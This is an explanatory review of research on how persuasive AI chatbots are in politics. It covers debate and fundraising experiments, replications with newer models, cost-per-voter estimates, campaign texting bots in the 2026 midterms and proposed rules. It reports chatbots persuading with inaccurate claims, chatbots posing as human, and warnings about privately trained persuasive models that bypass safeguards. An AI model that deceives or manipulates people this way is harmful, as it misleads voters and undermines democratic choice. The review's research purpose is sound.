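The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They were coached for about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Among participants who had opposed the position they heard defended, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

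The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. Under these limits, the AI did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, plausible range −1.7 to 1.6) and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Its advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can write in the time rather than from better judgement about what to say. The test changed length and speed together, so it cannot show which matters more.

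The AI was also better than people at raising money. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years increased donations from a £1 bonus by about 7 pence, while the AI increased them by 21 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

Argyle's judgement no longer holds for text conversations between strangers. It may still hold elsewhere, because the team did not test speech, face-to-face meetings or persuaders whom people already knew and trusted. The platform also stopped the human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, which may have slowed them more than a real campaign would.

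### An independent test with newer models

Replication by another team is especially valuable because the petition experiments and the comparison with experts share several authors with the Science study, and outsiders cannot read most of the conversations. AISI does not allow its researchers to share transcripts with third parties. Lin and colleagues also keep their transcripts private and declined a referee's request to publish their full code, because the material could help someone train a more persuasive model.

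*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), a Yale University study released in March 2026, tested seven models on 19,145 Americans. The chatbots tried to change people's views on either a $15 minimum wage or in-state college tuition for immigrants without legal status. On tuition, they raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign-style video. On the minimum wage, they raised opposition by 13.6 points. The video for that issue failed to display, so the team used an adjusted estimate of 5.9 points from its own earlier research for comparison.

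A second experiment included GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all newer than the models in the December papers. Average effects ranged from 11.8 percentage points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude. This experiment had no video, so the claim that these newer models are more persuasive than advertising depends on comparing them with the earlier results. Still, an independent team has found large effects with other models in another country. The team recruited through Prolific, a paid survey panel, so the objection about paid volunteers applies here too.

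Chen and colleagues copied the Science study's information prompt but did not reproduce the advantage of facts and evidence. Overall, the prompt worked no better than telling the model to persuade. With GPT-5, it cut the effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. Claude and Grok did slightly better with it, but by less than the margin of error. In the conversations, heavier use of sources and numbers was not clearly associated with attitude change. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, by contrast, found that the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across their human and AI groups. Chen's team rated how prominent the evidence was, while Hackenburg and Wagner's team counted claims. Neither team varied the number of claims directly.

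The referees had already questioned this part of the Nature paper. Nai and Vargiu asked whether it was surprising that the chatbots were polite and factual, since they had been told to be. Lin and colleagues replied with a condition in their Polish experiment in which the chatbot received no advice on how to persuade. It used nearly the same strategies as chatbots given advice and was not significantly less persuasive. Another referee called the prompt that banned facts "extremely lobotomizing", so Lin and colleagues supplied samples to show that its output was still coherent, including one that compared the economy to a garden and Mark Carney to a skilled gardener.

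Like several press accounts, Argyle went beyond the December evidence by writing that false information had persuaded people just as well as true claims. In the later comparison with experts, however, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

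## The dispute over election risk

People who fear that chatbots will sway elections and people who doubt it mostly accept the same experimental results. Sacha Altay, one of the doubters, called the effects much bigger than those of classic campaigns. The two camps disagree about how many voters will ever have conversations like the ones in the experiments, and about how much of the effect would remain in a real campaign.

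### The two positions

In an article for King's College London, Lukasz Olejnik calls language models "perfect tools for political persuasion". They work cheaply, at any hour and in any language, and he argues that they need only appear to offer substantial information. The article relies on the election experiments, where the effects were larger than video advertisements typically produce.

The Science study warned, in a passage quoted by LSE, that even people with limited computing power could train highly persuasive models, bypassing the safeguards on the largest commercial systems. Its results make this plausible, since a reward model made a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. The study also warned that powerful organisations with privileged access to such training could gain "a substantial advantage" in shaping opinion. Campaigns by either group could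 also spread many false claims, given how inaccurate the study's most persuasive conversations were.

Altay and Felix Simon, a researcher at Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, had already argued the opposite. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) concluded that traditional sources of influence had overshadowed generative AI in the 2024 elections. Those elections are a limited guide to persuasive chatbots, however; one of the main American vendors of AI campaign texting launched only in 2025.

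Simon gave more general reasons in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, published in October 2025, two months before the Science study. Political views are hard to shift, people are sceptical of political messages, and any message must compete for attention. People also discount information from politicians and media they distrust, and Simon expects them to treat chatbots the same way. Simon was more worried that governments, parties and news media would lose people's trust by using AI carelessly, even if nobody's vote changed.

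Other sceptics expect people's habits and competing messages to limit AI's effect on elections. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will go on consuming little political news however much AI produces. In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Tom Stafford expects anyone whom a chatbot persuades during a campaign to meet persuasion from the other side too. Stafford also argues that people will stop trusting models that lie, but this requires people to notice the lies, and participants in the comparison with expert persuaders showed little sign of doing so.

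The *Science* study supports the sceptics on reach, saying that long conversations full of information, which persuade best, may be the hardest to achieve in the real world. Ben Tappin, the co-lead author, told LSE that the public should be "clear-eyed about both its potential and its limitations". *How AI is shaping elections*, by Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen, added in May 2026 that researchers still knew very little about how ordinary people use AI to engage with politics.

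### What it costs to persuade a voter

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) takes into account the difficulty of getting voters' attention. It estimates that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertising. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports the published version's range as $48 to $75.

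The estimate starts from an experiment on support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition. Chatbots and a video each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points a month later. A "persuaded voter" is therefore one more person who supports a policy after a month, not one more vote for a candidate.

The team then spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements to recruit people to talk to the model, and got 55 conversations. Each cost $3.68, including the cost of running the model. If 5 people in 100 stay persuaded, it takes 20 conversations to gain one supporter, at a cost of about $74. Offering people $1 to talk lowered the cost per supporter to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific lowered it to $48.

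Campaign practitioners quoted the team a price of $50 per thousand views for the video. Participants in the experiment had to watch the video and pay attention, so the researchers assumed that only 1% of its effect would survive in real life. On that assumption, 10,000 views would cost $500 and persuade 5 people, or $100 per person.

The ranking depends heavily on the assumption that only 1% of the video's effect would survive. Chen and colleagues had asked 12 academics and practitioners how much would survive, and the median answer was 14%. They used the lowest answer because real campaign effects are often minimal and experts tend to overestimate persuasion, but they left the chatbot's effect at 100%. With the median answer, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. It becomes cheaper than even the $48 chatbot once slightly more than 2% of its effect survives.

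Some difference in treatment is fair, because a person who answers a chatbot is paying at least some attention. But the researchers' transcripts suggested that Prolific participants were more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than people who came through Meta. Later models, however, have proved more persuasive than the ones in this experiment. Doubling the chatbot's lasting effect would halve its cost to between $24 and $37, still well above $7, so the study doesn't establish that chatbots are the cheaper method.

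The paper makes a better case that chatbot persuasion is hard to scale. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing it to 130 million Americans would persuade about 57,000. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000, even on the pessimistic 1% assumption. On that assumption, the two methods persuade nearly the same share of the people they reach, and on any higher estimate video persuades a larger share. Recruiting through Prolific could persuade only some 5,500 voters, because it has about 110,000 active American users.

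### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns have since tried AI persuasion on real voters. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, Defend Our Courts, a Democratic-aligned group, used a virtual assistant from the company Convos to support the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. It texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, and over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). The reply rate was again about 0.9%. Taylor won easily, but the number of replies doesn't show how many votes the texts added.

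Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was about halfway to its target of more than 100 for 2026, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). A person usually writes the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Another vendor, Vector Political, told NPR that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those go on to exchange ten or more texts. Vector Political's totals of 2.5 million texts and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations amount to about one conversation per hundred texts. The two sets of figures may be compatible if many people received several texts.

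Republicans were adopting the technology faster than Democrats, and one operative told Axios that persuasive AI phone calls were coming soon (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026). Some Democrats used it reluctantly. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (30 October), the West Virginia candidate Ace Parsi said he was "personally pretty against AI" but was using chatbots to text voters anyway. CBS found that the systems record what voters care about and only sometimes try to change their minds. Campaigns may therefore find them worth buying even if they persuade hardly anyone.

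The number of voters persuaded is the number contacted, multiplied by the share who talk and the share of those who change their minds. The table applies this to one million voters. The 2% column is close to the immediate gain in vote intention among Americans in the Nature study, and the 5% column uses the effect on policy views that Chen and colleagues measured a month later. Both columns assume that a real campaign would have the same effect as the experiments and that every reply would become a full conversation.

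| Share who talk | Conversations | Voters moved if 2% change | Voters moved if 5% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% (observed in Wisconsin) | 9,000 | 180 | 450 |
| 5% (low end of Vector Political's claim) | 50,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| 10% (high end of that claim) | 100,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| 50% (assumption, for illustration) | 500,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 |

At the Wisconsin rate, a campaign would move fewer than one voter in 2,000 of those it texted. That could decide an extremely close race but not most others. Raising the share of those voters who talk to the chatbot from 0.9% to 10% would matter far more than any improvement the experiments have found in its arguments.

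### Assistants that voters consult

A general assistant such as ChatGPT doesn't need to win the voter's attention, because the voter starts the conversation. This weakens Simon's objection about scarce attention. But such an assistant has no candidate to promote, unless its developer gives it a bias or it picks one up in training. The fact that a chatbot can persuade people when told to is therefore poor evidence that ordinary assistants are changing how people vote.

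For AISI's other 2025 study of this kind of use, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 general election. Nine percent named chatbots as a source of political information in the previous four weeks, compared with 54% for television. On a separate question, 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used one to research politics or current affairs before the election. AISI's own summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, featured the higher result from this second question.

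The team then ran randomised trials with 2,858 people. Participants rated true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and COVID-19 on a seven-point scale. They researched two of those topics and rated the claims again. In the first trial, 1,147 people used either a search engine or one of three chatbots. Both groups came to believe true claims more and false claims less, and the changes were almost the same size in each group. Both also moved toward progressive positions to a similar degree. The chatbot users took about 18 minutes and the search users 20.

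In a second trial, the researchers told GPT-4o either to argue for a randomly chosen side or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction made a detectable difference. The trial mainly tested whether people could tell true claims from false ones, so this result does not necessarily contradict the December papers. Because the chatbot's side was random, shifts in opposite directions may also have cancelled out. Luettgau and colleagues cautioned that they had left out models known for strong political bias, which might change beliefs more.

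Use seems to have grown since. In the 2026 survey by Yousefi and colleagues, 20.3% of 2,137 UK adults said they got political information from chatbots, though this is only roughly comparable with AISI's 9% because the samples differed. The most common political use was checking facts (35.8%), mostly claims people had seen on social media. Only 4.5% had used AI to help decide whom to vote for, while 14.1% were open to doing so. The article suggests that this larger group could be important in an election, but these people only might ask for advice, and the survey can't show how many would follow it.

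American figures are similar. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites surveys finding that 10–15% of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes one of them, Adam Johnson of West Virginia, who spent hours going through a midterm ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot told Johnson that it shouldn't say how to vote but could compare candidates on criteria he chose. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins, warned NPR that such a conversation can reinforce the way a voter already leans. Most political use is more mundane. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5% of users' political messages.

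The accuracy of these answers is mixed. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time on average. But just before the midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it is fair to compare chatbots with what voters would otherwise do, which is rarely hours of research. Hsu reported in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that an MIT team studying chatbots' election answers considered it too early for definitive conclusions about political bias.

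None of these studies or reports measured whether campaign chatbots or general assistants affected votes. The closest evidence is self-reported. In AISI's survey, 40% of those who had used chatbots for political information felt some influence on their voting intentions, and most of them felt encouraged to vote. In the 2026 British survey, among people who had asked AI about a politician, 10.1% said they came away with a less favourable view and 9.6% with a more favourable one. A campaign could get better evidence by texting a random half of its list, then comparing turnout records and asking both halves how they voted.

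### Proposed remedies

In their *Nature* commentary, Vargiu and Nai called for disclosure and for openness about training aims. California and North Dakota already require campaigns to tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant, and New Jersey may require campaigns to disclose AI-generated election information. There is no federal rule. Twenty-nine states ban political deepfakes or require labels on them, but Deseret News (2026) pointed out that these laws don't affect how a chatbot describes a candidate.

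Labeling chatbots as AI may do little to make them less persuasive. In the tuition experiment by Chen and colleagues, chatbots that claimed to be human and chatbots that said they were AI were equally persuasive, both immediately and five weeks later. The experiment didn't test a label naming the campaign behind the chatbot. Voters may still have a right to know what they are talking to. Josh Justice, who runs a conventional political texting company, told NPR that a disclaimer would make AI texting "a lot better" but that using it to communicate with voters would still be unethical.

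Openness about training matters more for general assistants, whose users can't see what developers trained them to do. It would be harder to enforce against someone who privately trains an open model to persuade. Rules for campaigns would cover some of those cases, but probably not ones involving a foreign government or an anonymous group.

Other proposals deal with accuracy. Velez would prefer election tools that draw on a curated and verified database rather than the whole internet. In *Electoral Hallucinations*, the British think tank Demos tested five AI services on a single day before the 2026 Scottish election, found them unreliable and urged the government to close a gap in regulation.

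In a 2026 essay, Simon distinguishes persuasion from manipulation, and regulators would need to do the same. Campaigns exist to persuade voters, and a ban on persuasive chatbots would cover even one that argued accurately and named its sponsor. A narrower rule could target invented evidence and hidden sponsors, but it would be hard to apply. In the Science study, GPT-4o became less accurate when researchers simply asked it for facts and evidence, so a campaign could spread falsehoods without intending to deceive anyone.
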